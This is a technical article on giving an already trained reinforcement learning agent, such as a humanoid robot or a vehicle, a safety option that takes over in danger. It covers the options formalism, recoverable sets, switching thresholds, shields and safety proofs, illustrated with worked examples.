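# Adding a safety option to a trained reinforcement learning agent without retraining it

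## Policies, options and the problem of a trained but unsafe agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. A policy can do its task very well and still cause damage on the rare occasions when it fails. Engineers can retrain the policy with safety in mind, or leave it as it is and add another policy that takes over in danger. They can describe that addition precisely with the options formalism, a part of reinforcement learning theory that dates from 1999.

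### A robot that rarely falls

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a single neural network to make it copy recorded human movement, including running, crawling, dancing and boxing. They ran 124 different motion sequences on the physical robot, once each, and it completed 123. Training took seven days on 128 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 21,000 GPU-hours. Luo and colleagues list the lack of a formal treatment of safety as a limitation and acknowledge that the robot may lose its balance under extreme conditions or in very dynamic motions.

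In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same model of robot with a different walking controller. They warn that one uncontrolled fall can destroy a humanoid's sensors and damage its actuators, the motors that drive the joints, beyond repair. Their hardware experiments identified six main causes of falls: sensor noise, outside forces, slipping, tripping, control delays, and differences between the robot's real and simulated dynamics. Real falls usually combine several of these. In 99 percent of simulated falls where the walking policy kept running, protected parts such as the head and hands hit something. Acrobatics are riskier. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a fixed side-flip policy under random disturbances. The robot completed 80.7 percent of its flips and struck its head in 15.5 percent.

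The policy could instead be retrained with a penalty for bad falls. The 21,000 GPU-hours of training SONIC needed are a weaker argument against this than they used to be. In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) learned a differentiable model of the robot's dynamics, trained a motion-copying policy inside it, and outperformed SONIC's released network in three hours on one GPU. They used a faster GPU and less than half as much motion data, but neither difference comes close to explaining a more than thousandfold reduction in GPU-hours. On their benchmark of 129,514 motions, the SONIC network failed 179 times, or about once in 720. Although that rate is low, a robot that works all day would have many chances to fail.

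Even when training takes little compute, a team that deploys somebody else's policy may not have the data or the simulator used to train it. A retrained policy is also a new policy, so somebody has to establish its result of 123 out of 124 again.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state sₜ₊₁. In SONIC, the state contains the reference movement to copy and a ten-step history of the joint positions and velocities, the robot's rotation, the direction of gravity and the previous action. An action is a set of target positions for the joints. The reward goes up as the robot gets closer to the reference movement, and penalty terms encourage smooth and stable motion.

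"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. This is only approximately true for a real robot, but including recent history in the state, as Luo and colleagues do, makes the approximation more accurate.

The symbol for a policy is π, and π(s, a) is the probability that it gives action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

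rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces a reward's weight to about 35 percent. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that. V(s) must equal the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Most learning algorithms use this relation in some form.

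A value function reflects harm only through the reward. Suppose a fall ends the episode but carries no penalty of its own. The agent then loses the reward it would have collected afterwards, and it loses the same amount whether it lands softly or smashes its head camera. Even an excellent value function can therefore give the agent no reason to fall gently.

### What an option is and how it runs

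Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the word "option" for a policy packaged with conditions on its use. An option has three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π is the policy that supplies the actions while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that a running option stops there.

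*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still defines an option by the same three parts and describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. In practice, β may be a neural network's output, a simple threshold, or a rule triggered by an event.

One of the original examples is a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. An engineer has written the docking policy by hand, and it covers only situations where the robot can see the charger. So I is the set of states with the charger in sight. β is 1 once the robot has docked, and also 1 in every state outside I. Let it be 0 everywhere else. Execution then goes like this:

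1. The robot is in a corridor with no charger in view. Its state lies outside I, so docking is not among its choices.
2. It turns a corner and the charger appears. Docking becomes available, though the agent is free to do something else.
3. The agent selects docking. π gives a movement and the robot carries it out.
4. The robot arrives in a new state, and β applies to that state. If the charger is still in view and the robot has not docked, β is 0 and π gives the next movement.
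5. This repeats until the robot docks, or until a passing trolley blocks its view of the charger. In both cases β is 1, the option ends, and the agent chooses again.

Because β applies on arrival in a new state, every option runs for at least one step, even if the agent should not have started it in that state. Values of β between 0 and 1 make the stopping time random. An option with β = 0.1 in every state lasts ten steps on average.

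For options of this kind, Sutton and colleagues consider it natural to require that every state where the option might continue also be a state where it might start, or {s : β(s) < 1} ⊆ I. The docking option satisfies this condition, since β is 1 everywhere outside I. The condition means that π only has to be defined on I, because a running option stops as soon as it leaves I. Without it, the docking policy might still be running with no charger in view, a situation it wasn't designed to handle.

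The inclusion need not hold in reverse. For example, a robot might be allowed to start an option in a doorway even though the same option, if already running, always stops when the robot reaches that doorway. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, notes that authors often assume an option can start in any state, in which case the inclusion holds automatically.

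### Time limits

The docking option is a Markov option, so its decisions depend only on the current state. A 30-second time limit would make them depend on elapsed time as well. The robot could be in the same spot, with the same view, after five seconds and after thirty, but it should keep trying to dock in the first case and stop in the second.

Sutton and colleagues therefore allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but not on earlier events. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a designer can keep the Markov property by replacing a fixed time limit with a constant probability of stopping. Setting β = 1/H at every step gives an average duration of H steps, but it puts no upper limit on any particular run, which is a real drawback for a safety mechanism.

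### Choosing among options

A policy over options, written μ, gives the probability of selecting each option available in the current state. The chosen option runs until it terminates, and then μ selects again.

Ordinary actions can also be treated as options. The option for "turn left" can start wherever turning left is possible, its policy always selects "turn left", and its β is 1 everywhere, so it stops after one step. Every decision is then a choice among options, even for an agent that mixes single movements with long routines like docking.

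A policy over options also determines which action the agent takes at each step, but the current state is usually not enough to predict that action. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot with one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down. Both options may pass through the same arm position but call for opposite movements there, so predicting the robot's next action requires knowing which option is running.

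Their first theorem describes the agent's decision problem at the level of μ. In any MDP with a fixed set of options, an agent that chooses only among those options and lets each one run to its end faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), which is an MDP whose actions may take varying amounts of time.

The proof is short. An SMDP needs states, actions, an expected discounted reward for each state and action, and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. The states are those of the MDP and the actions are the options. The MDP, together with each option's π and β, fixes the rest, because nothing from before the start of an option affects how it unfolds. An option that remembered earlier events would break the argument. For an option o that starts in state s and lasts k steps, the value becomes

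Q(s, o) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)]

where E denotes the expected value, and V is now the value of following μ from the state in which the option ends.

Planning and learning methods for SMDPs, with their convergence proofs, therefore carry over to options. However, the theorem treats each option as an indivisible unit, which can hide unsafe behavior within it. At the level of μ, a robot that clips a table on its way to the charger looks the same as one that docks cleanly, unless the reward penalizes the collision. The theorem also assumes that options run to their end, whereas a safety mechanism will often need to interrupt them. Sutton and colleagues prove a separate result about interrupting options whenever a switch has higher value.

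### From speed to safety

Sutton and colleagues used options to speed up planning and learning. Their main illustration is a grid of four rooms. Each room has two options, one for walking to each doorway from anywhere in the room. They planned a route to a goal by repeatedly updating the value of every cell. Correct values spread outwards from the goal by only one cell per round with single steps, but reached every cell within two rounds with the doorway options. Agents that learned by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with these options, even on their first attempt.

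Options did not make better behaviour possible, though. The best policy over single actions is always at least as good as the best policy over options, and planning with the doorway options alone could not solve the task when the goal was in the middle of a room. A perfect task policy with the right reward could therefore already provide any safety that an extra option adds, but the option is useful because nobody has such a policy.

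A quarter of a century later, the overview by Klissarov and colleagues still lists the benefits of such hierarchies as exploration, credit assignment (working out which decisions led to an outcome), transfer, planning and interpretability. It has no separate heading for safety, which comes up mainly as the hope that people can follow and correct an agent whose steps have names.

Work on using options directly for safety came late. In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) trained options to favor states where the agent predicts its return reliably, which reduced the variance of the return. This is a rather limited notion of safety, because a robot that breaks its hand in the same way every time also has a low-variance return.

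*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ordinary meaning. Ascari and colleagues train a safety critic, a learned estimate of future harm, to predict the probability that an option will finish without breaking a safety rule. This probability is the product of the probabilities for each step, so an option of twenty steps that are each 99 percent safe finishes safely about 82 percent of the time. The agent uses these predictions to select risky options less often. On the larger of two simulated driving maps, this cut safety violations during training by 87 percent compared with the same learner without the critic. The test assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, which are favourable conditions for the method.

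Both methods shape the agent's behaviour while it is still learning its task, but the G1's policy has finished learning. Meng and colleagues added a protective policy to their walking controller that stays inactive until a predictor predicts an unavoidable fall. Training the protective policy took 280 GPU-hours, compared with 21,000 for SONIC, and did not change the walking controller. In the options framework, the trained policy becomes a base option and the protective policy a safety option. The question is whether a safety option can make the base option safe without changing it.

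## How a base option and a safety option fit together

An engineer joins the two options by choosing the states in which each may start and those in which it must stop, without changing either policy. These choices determine the handoffs, the moments when control passes from one option to the other. If they are poor, the agent can crash even when both policies are good.

### The pair as two options

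The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which the safety option can still prevent harm. If the option's policy took over in one of these states and kept control, the agent would stay in R and never reach a harmful state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) builds on an older control-engineering design that pairs a trusted controller with an untrusted one. It uses the same definition of R and notes that R has to allow for inertia. A state that looks harmless can be outside R because the agent is moving too fast for the safety option to prevent harm.

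Write π_b for the base policy and π_s for the safety policy. The pair then looks like this:

| Option | May start in | Must stop in |
|---|---|---|
| Base option, policy π_b | I_b, the states in R from which one more step of π_b is certain to end in R | every state outside I_b |
| Safety option, policy π_s | R | C, the states where the base option can safely resume |

The base option's termination condition is 0 in I_b and 1 everywhere else. The safety option's is 1 in C and 0 in the rest of R. The pair avoids harm if four conditions hold:

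1. The agent starts in R.
2. From any state in I_b, one step of π_b leads to a state in R.
3. From any state in R, one step of π_s leads to a state in R.
4. C lies inside I_b.

Under these conditions the agent never leaves R, so the safety option can start whenever the base option has to stop. The agent therefore has an option available in every state it can reach, and formal proofs of safety build on this argument.

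The policy over options needs no training. When the base option stops outside I_b, only the safety option is available. When the safety option stops in C, both are available, and the agent picks the base option.

### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle is d cells from a wall and moves v cells per step. Braking lowers v by 1 before the vehicle moves, so from speed 4 it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before stopping. From speed v it covers v(v − 1)/2 cells. It hits the wall if d falls to 0, so a state is recoverable when d > v(v − 1)/2.

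The base policy holds speed 4 regardless of the wall. One base step reduces d by 4, and the result must still exceed 6. At this speed, I_b therefore contains distances of 11 or more, while R contains distances of 7 or more. The table shows three runs, with each state written as distance, speed.

| Step | Handoff at d = 10 | Handoff one step too late | Start at d = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 | 11, 4 |
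| 1 | brake: 7, 3 | base: 6, 4 | base: 7, 4 |
| 2 | brake: 5, 2 | brake: 3, 3 | brake: 4, 3 |
| 3 | brake: 4, 1 | brake: 1, 2 | brake: 2, 2 |
| 4 | brake: 4, 0 | brake: 0, 1 (crash) | brake: 1, 1 |
| 5 | | | brake: 1, 0 |

At d = 10, control must pass to the safety option immediately. Braking at this point stops the vehicle 4 cells short of the wall, but after one more base step, the vehicle hits the wall even with full braking.

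At d = 11 the base option may take another step, because 7 is still recoverable. The vehicle then stops with one cell in front of it, and any forward movement would take it into the wall. No choice of C can bring the base option back, so the vehicle never finishes its trip, although it is undamaged.

The four conditions allow this outcome because they only concern harm. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots with backup controllers, also requires the safe controller to bring the system, in finite time, from every safe state to a state where the task controller can resume. Its safety theorem doesn't need this requirement. A safety option that can only brake cannot meet it when the agent is in front of a wall, but one that can also reverse might.

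### The control loop

The whole arrangement fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
s ← current state                      # must lie in R
option ← base if s ∈ I_b, else safety

repeat until the task ends:
    if option = base and s ∉ I_b:
        option ← safety                # handoff
    else if option = safety and s ∈ C:
        option ← base                  # resume

    if option = base:  a ← action from π_b(s)
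    else:              a ← action from π_s(s)

    carry out a
    s ← new state
```

The two tests at the top of the loop form the switching rule, which decides which option acts. The rule runs at every step because the base option's termination condition includes the danger. If that condition were 1 only at the destination, the agent would choose the base option once and not reconsider until it arrived or crashed.

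Less frequent checks require a larger margin. If the vehicle commits to three base steps at a time, it covers 12 cells before the next check and must still have more than 6 left, so it has to hand off at any distance up to 18. Similarly, SOTER's decision module runs once per period and checks two periods ahead, so that the safe controller acts at least once before the system can leave the safe set. Frequent checks can take little computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports an average decision time of 0.028 milliseconds on a path-following robot and a worst case of 4.13 milliseconds, which is under a tenth of the control period.

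Sutton and colleagues prove that re-evaluating options at every step can also improve performance. While option o runs in state s, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing, with V(s), the value of stopping and choosing again. If it stops whenever V(s) is larger, the resulting policy is at least as good as the original in every state, and strictly better in any state from which it has some chance of interrupting an option. In their navigation example, seven controllers each steered towards a different landmark. The agent took 600 steps to reach its goal when each controller ran to its end, and 474 with interruption. The best policy over single movements took 425.

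However, if the vehicle earned reward for distance covered, a value-based rule could interrupt its braking because driving on had a higher estimated value. The safety option therefore needs a different rule from the base option. It should keep control until the state enters C, regardless of the task's estimated value.

### Testing the state or the proposed action

I_b depends on what the base policy would do next, but an engineer can avoid having to predict this by assuming the worst case. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common technique, which is to shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one time step and hand off to the safety option whenever the state is outside the smaller set. SOTER also accounts for everything any controller could do, so its users need to know the range of possible actions but don't have to analyse the task controller.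 This is convenient if that controller is a large neural network.

This kind of caution leads to earlier handoffs. Suppose the vehicle can speed up by 1 per step. From speed 4, the worst action takes it to speed 5, where it covers 5 cells and then needs more than 10 cells to stop, so the state test requires a distance of at least 16 cells. A vehicle that starts 22 cells out at speed 4 moves to 18 and then to 14, where it hands off, and it stops 8 cells short instead of 4.

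Testing the proposed action is less wasteful. The program gets the base policy's action, predicts the next state, and hands off to the safety option if that state lies outside R. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses this condition. The vehicle's base policy proposes speed 4, so the handoff comes at 10. *Learning When to Act* (2026) also predicts one step ahead from the learned policy's action. Its threshold is strictly below the angle at which the backup controller would reach its maximum force, so the controller keeps some force in reserve.

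The action test needs a model of the next step. Fitting it into the options formalism also takes some care, because an option's termination condition depends on the state. If the base policy is deterministic, the state determines the action, so the action test is also a test on the state. If the policy is stochastic, the same state may sometimes pass the test and sometimes fail it. The engineer can then treat the sampled action as part of the state, or require that every action the policy might sample would pass.

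Without a model, a safety critic can make the prediction instead. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) uses the task policy's action only if the critic's estimate of discounted future violations stays below a limit. However, a critic trained on the base policy predicts what happens if the base policy continues, whereas R depends on whether the safety option could still rescue the agent.

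In the vehicle example, the base policy crashes from any distance, so the critic's estimate depends only on how soon the crash comes. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per step and the vehicle passes through distances of 22, 18, 14, 10 and 6 from the wall. With a limit of 0.5, it hands off to the safety option at 22, much earlier than necessary. With a limit of 0.7 it hands off at 10, and with 0.8 at 6, which is too late to avoid the wall. The critic's estimates are exact in all three cases, but only the 0.7 limit happens to match the vehicle's braking distance.

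### Separate thresholds for leaving and resuming

In the table, the safety option kept control until the vehicle stood still. Suppose it then gives control back whenever one base step would be recoverable, and the base policy speeds up by 1 per step until it reaches 4. From 4 cells out, the base option moves the vehicle to 3 cells at speed 1. Another base step would be unrecoverable, so the safety option brakes and the vehicle stops. The base option resumes, and the same thing happens at 2 cells and at 1. Control switches between the options six times in six steps, and the vehicle ends up stuck against the wall.

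Every state along the way is recoverable, so the switching breaks none of the four conditions, but it still has a drawback. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety filters, which are programs that adjust a controller's unsafe actions. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations turn the filter on and off, which degrades performance and wears out actuators.

The usual remedy is to make C clearly smaller than I_b, so that the base option needs more room to resume than to continue. For instance, the engineer can require that the base option be able to run for at least m steps before the next handoff. With m = 2, a stationary vehicle needs at least 5 cells of free space, so it remains stopped if it has only 4. With m = 5, it needs at least 21.

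*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) approximates this rule without simulating the m steps. It mainly checks whether the safety margin would last m steps at its current rate of change. A rough estimate is enough because the test for leaving still protects the system if control returns too early. A rule that guaranteed m steps without another switch might keep the backup controller in control for too long. SOTER lets the programmer choose the size of the gap. A wider gap reduces switching but keeps the conservative controller running for longer.

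Between the two thresholds, the state alone does not determine which option acts. With m = 5, a vehicle 10 cells from the wall waits if the safety option is in control and drives on if the base option is. The variable `option` in the pseudocode records which option is in control.

Designers can also make the switch back to the task controller depend on how long the trusted controller has been in charge, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). Like the 30-second limit on docking, this rule makes the safety option semi-Markov. The flight-simulator experiments in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used recovery controllers that never return control. This prevents oscillation, but it also ends the mission after every false alarm, meaning a handoff in a state where the base option would have stayed safe.

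Rapid switching becomes dangerous when the sensors are noisy. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle to pass an obstacle on either side. The policy steered left from one half of the road and right from the other. When the vehicle started exactly in the middle, with small errors in its measured position, it kept switching between left and right and drove into the obstacle, although sticking to either direction would have been safe.

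They then trained one policy for each side, let the two regions overlap around the middle, and had the vehicle keep its current policy until it left that policy's region. The overlap has to be wider than the measurement error. In the test, the overlap was at least 0.11 units wide, the error was 0.1, and the vehicle cleared the obstacle from all five starting points. Both policies pursued the task, so the experiment illustrates the switching problem but does not test a safety option. With a base and safety pair, noise can also make a state outside I_b look like it is inside, so the engineer has to add a margin. If the vehicle's distance sensor can be off by one cell, the base option should require a reading of 12 instead of 11.

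### Where the sets come from

Few real tasks have a formula as simple as v(v − 1)/2, but driving comes close. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, gave a simulated car options for changing speed, changing lanes and carrying on as before. For each option, a program imagines the car already at its target speed and position, and checks the gap Δx to the vehicle ahead:

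min(Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > Δx_safe

Here v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following vehicles, b is their maximum deceleration, and Δx_safe is the smallest gap allowed. If the leading vehicle is standing still, this is the continuous version of the wall example. When a state fails the check, De Cooman and Suykens remove it from the option's initiation set and add it to the termination set. They don't need to list these sets in advance, because the program repeats the check at every step for the car's current state.

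A car in a dangerous state might have no other option available, so an emergency option brakes as hard as the limits allow. It can start in any state, so the car always has an option, and it ends after one step. Braking isn't necessarily enough in every state, so the other checks have to keep the car in states where it is.

None of the learned policies crashed in the simulator, in training or in testing. Because this included a comparison policy that controlled speed and position directly, without options, under the same braking limits, the safety can be attributed to the braking check. With options, lane changes were steady and took about five seconds, while the comparison policy's were irregular and often abrupt. A hybrid that controlled speed directly and used options for changing lanes earned the highest average reward. Training took roughly 10 to 30 percent longer with options. The other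 cars in the simulator followed fixed rules, which makes worst-case assumptions about them easier to satisfy than on a real road.

De Cooman and Suykens wrote the options by hand and trained the policy that chose among them. Graves, Jin and Luo (2020), in *LISPR*, started from the situation of this section, with a finished policy that they could not change. Certification or a licence, they note, may require a system to use a policy as it is. They package it as a "primal option" and learn its initiation set. A predictor G(s) estimates the return that the fixed policy would collect from state s in the new task, and the initiation set is

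L = {s : G(s) ≥ τ(s)}

where τ is a minimum acceptable return. The primal option ends outside L. A recovery option starts there and ends on entering L, and its training reward includes G at the point of entry, so it learns to deliver the agent to states from which the fixed policy does well.

If the threshold τ(s) is exactly the value of the recovery option, the pair does at least as well as the fixed policy alone from every state. In practice, learned estimates of that value tend to be too high, which leaves the fixed policy underused. Graves and colleagues therefore used an estimate of the pair's value as the threshold.

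In one test, the fixed policy was a simple rule that steered a robot towards its goal and ignored pedestrians. It collided often, so its average return was just under 0.1. The combined system learned to avoid people within 100,000 updates, while an agent trained from scratch needed up to a million. Another agent trained from scratch, with well-tuned exploration, did nearly as well as the combined system, so much of the combined system's advantage came from better exploration.

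The primal option in LISPR has almost the same structure as a base option, but return determines where it may run. A better recovery option therefore shrinks L, because the fixed policy then has the higher return in fewer states, whereas a better safety option enlarges R and with it the region where the base option may keep working. LISPR also uses the same boundary for leaving and resuming, so it lacks the gap that prevents rapid switching.

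### The states that the safety option receives

R depends on what the safety policy does, which may differ from what its designers expect. Suppose an engineer trains a braking policy at speeds up to 3, where it brakes perfectly. At speed 4, which was not included in training, it coasts for one step before braking. If it takes control at d = 10, the vehicle coasts to d = 6 and then crashes. With this policy, a state at speed 4 is recoverable only if d is greater than 10, so the base option has to end one step earlier, at d = 14.

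The base option may hand over control in states unlike those in which the safety policy trained. This mismatch is probably common, because a policy rewarded for speed tends to reach the handoff moving fast and in the middle of a movement. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that, because of inertia and delays, the safety controller may take over too late to keep the system safe. The mismatch can be worse if the safety policy takes recent movements as input, as SONIC does, because at the handoff it receives a history that a different policy produced.

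An engineer can run the base policy with the switching rule in place, record the states at each handoff, and train the safety policy from those states. A fixed base policy makes this easier because it won't drift away from the recorded states while the safety policy trains. Moving a threshold or replacing the base policy changes where the handoffs happen, so the engineer has to check the safety option again after either change.

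Zhou and colleagues describe their task and recovery policies as two options, with the task option stopping in any state that violates a constraint. Taken literally, this means control would pass to the recovery policy only after the vehicle had hit the wall. Their actual switching rule applies the critic test to the proposed action, so the switch can happen before a violation.

The paper builds on Recovery RL, which trains a recovery policy alongside the task policy. On a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles without collapsing, Recovery RL averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with about 70 for simple reward penalties. But its recovery policy was hard to train. When staying upright was given a lot of weight, the policy ignored obstacles, and when it was given little, the robot collapsed in front of them. The paper attributes this to the conflict between the two aims, made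 worse by a shortage of examples from the recovery policy's own behaviour.

Their solution, applied to both policies at once, reduces the influence of the task reward during training wherever the critic predicts danger. Collisions fell by another third, to 4.4, while task reward fell by 5 percent. In a driving simulator, collisions were two thirds lower than with Recovery RL, but average task reward was a third lower, and these averages come from only three training runs. On proprietary driving data, a variant of the method reduced the collision rate by only 2 percent.

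With joint training, the task policy can learn to avoid states that the recovery policy handles badly. A fixed base policy cannot adapt, so the engineer has to train the safety option for whatever states the agent is in at the handoff, or move the handoff earlier.

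## What can be proved about the combination

The earliest proof about switching between options is about reward. Proofs of safety need stronger assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in making those assumptions true.

### Switching to the option with the higher value

By the interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues, an agent that follows a policy over options μ never loses value by stopping an option o early where Q(s, o) < V(s). Suppose first that the agent can interrupt only its first option and follows μ afterwards. Runs without an interruption are unchanged. In the other runs, the agent's expected return from the interruption onwards is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). Interrupting one option and then following μ is therefore at least as good as following μ throughout. The same argument applies to each later option, so in the limit the agent can interrupt throughout without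 losing value.

In the navigation example with seven landmarks, interruption closed 72 percent of the gap to the best policy that chooses single movements. In another example, a mass must move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at 1 and another at 2. Running both to their ends takes over 200 steps because the mass almost stops halfway, while interruption reduces this to 121 steps.

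For a fixed base policy, let μ be the best policy over the base and safety options. Always choosing the base option is one of the policies over options, so μ's expected return is at least that of the base policy alone. By the theorem, stopping the base option midway when the safety option has a higher value never lowers this return. If the values are exact, an engineer can therefore add a safety option to a finished policy without losing expected return.

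Adding the safety option doesn't make the agent safe, because the agent uses it only when stopping has a higher expected reward than continuing. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, a crash earns −c, and the safety option stops the robot for a reward of 0. If the base option would crash with probability p, continuing has an expected reward of (1 − p) − pc, so the agent switches to the safety option only when p exceeds 1/(1 + c). It never switches if c = 0, and if c = 20 it still continues whenever the probability of a crash is below about 4.8 percent.

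The values also have to be correct. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent but the learned value reflects a risk of 2 percent. With c = 20, the agent computes 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58 and continues, although the true value of continuing is −1.1. The theorem also allows the agent to skip any interruption, so even an agent that never hands off satisfies it.

### Staying in the recoverable set

A safety proof can avoid values altogether and use sets of states. Assume that the agent starts in the recoverable set R, that a program checks every base action one step ahead, and that the safety option never leaves R. Then the agent is in R at every step, by induction:

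1. At step 0 the agent is in R by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in R at step t. If the proposed base action passes the check, every state that could follow is in R.
3. If the action fails the check, the safety option acts instead, and one step of the safety option from R ends in R.
4. In both cases the agent is in R at step t + 1. Since R contains no harmful states, the agent never reaches one.

The proof doesn't depend on how the base policy works, so the policy could be a neural network that nobody understands, or even one trained to cause crashes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Online Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) used a backup controller in this way to override a policy learned in simulation, for robots with known dynamics.

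*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a converse about the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent safe forever. From any state outside this set, every policy that looks only at the current state has some chance of eventually causing harm. If one of these policies were certain to stay safe, the states it visits could be added to the set, so the set would not have been the largest. A better safety option can therefore enlarge R to this set at most.

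Each assumption in the induction can fail:

- **The agent starts in R.** Someone may switch on a robot that is already off balance, or push it out of R later. The proof no longer applies from there.
- **The prediction covers every possible next state.** A model fitted to dry roads leaves out the longer stopping distance on ice. A model that predicts the average next state leaves out rare gusts of wind.
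- **The agent knows its state.** If a sensor places a pedestrian a metre too far away, an unsafe action can pass the check.
- **The safety option stays in R.** An engineer may be able to prove this for a simple braking rule, but a neural network usually comes only with test results.
- **The list of harmful states is complete.** Hard braking can prevent a collision in front and cause one behind.
- **The check finishes in time.** If the computer is late, the base option acts for another step without a check.

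Experiments by Oh and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to know R. They trained a safety policy for a simulated car and tried two ways of deciding when the policy should take over. One used a learned estimate of whether the state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to rest without an accident. The simulation check had no violations in two tasks, with five training runs each. The learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two comparison methods without a filter. However, the simulation check had a perfect model, because the car itself drove in the same simulator.

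### Computing the check from a model

The induction takes R as given. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute R from a formal specification and a model of the environment. The program that enforces R is called a shield.

The specification is a set of rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. It can express both "the tank always holds at least one litre" and "an open valve stays open for at least three seconds". A program turns the rules into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks the history needed to check them, such as how long the valve has been open. The model is a coarse, finite abstraction of the environment, and it must allow everything the real environment could do.

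Together, the automaton and the model define a game between the agent and the environment. The agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such a game by working backwards:

1. Mark all unsafe states as dangerous.
2. Mark every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a dangerous state.
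3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The remaining states form the winning region, which is the largest R that the model permits. Any strategy that stays inside it can serve as the safety option. In their example, a delivery drone flies between buildings in a wind that may push it diagonally. A cell next to a building is dangerous if the wind could turn either a move north or a move east into a collision. Further rounds add cells to the dangerous set if the wind could force a collision two or three steps later.

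A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or it can correct the chosen action afterwards. Correction is the natural choice for a fixed policy, which may have no input for such a list. A shield that corrects actions replaces the unsafe ones and leaves the others unchanged.

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, which can be enormous. Engineers can shrink the game by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states and warn that real applications may need far more. An overly cautious model can also make a shield impossible. For example, if the wind in the model can blow the drone any distance in any direction, every state is dangerous and no shield exists.

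### Why small risks need a time limit

Sensors and motors fail occasionally. A model that ignores these failures is too optimistic, but if the model assumes they can fail at any step, there may be no safe action left. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore also describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the probability of harm within the next h steps is at most ε, given the safest possible behaviour afterwards. The time limit is necessary because an event with the same small probability at every step will happen eventually.

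The induction doesn't carry over to these shields. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that must keep its risk below 10 percent over four steps, and can do so only if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield allows the risky action at each step because the agent could still behave safely afterwards, so the agent may take it four times. If each use carried a 10 percent risk, the total would be 34 percent. Being in R is equally good at every step, but how much risk the agent can still take depends on how much it has already taken.

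### The safety of a whole option

Probabilistic Option Shielding, a method by Ascari and colleagues, uses a set of logical rules to obtain p(s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. Its safety critic estimates P(s, o), the expected product of these probabilities over a run of option o starting in s.

A recursion follows from separating off the first action. That action is safe with probability p(s, a) and leads to a new state s′. There, the option ends with probability β(s′), and nothing more can go wrong. Otherwise it continues, and the safety of the rest of the run is P(s′, o). So

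P(s, o) = E[p(s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(s′, o))]

If an option has three steps that are each 95 percent safe, the recursion gives a safety probability of 0.95 before the last step, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 before the middle step, and 0.95 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.857 before the first.

Multiplication assumes that, for a given run of states and actions, the steps fail independently, but one faulty sensor could affect all three. Even so, the error is limited. If each step has a 5 percent risk of failure, the total risk is 15 percent when failures never coincide and 5 percent when they always do, so the chance that no step fails is between 85 and 95 percent. The product, about 86 percent, is close to the pessimistic end.

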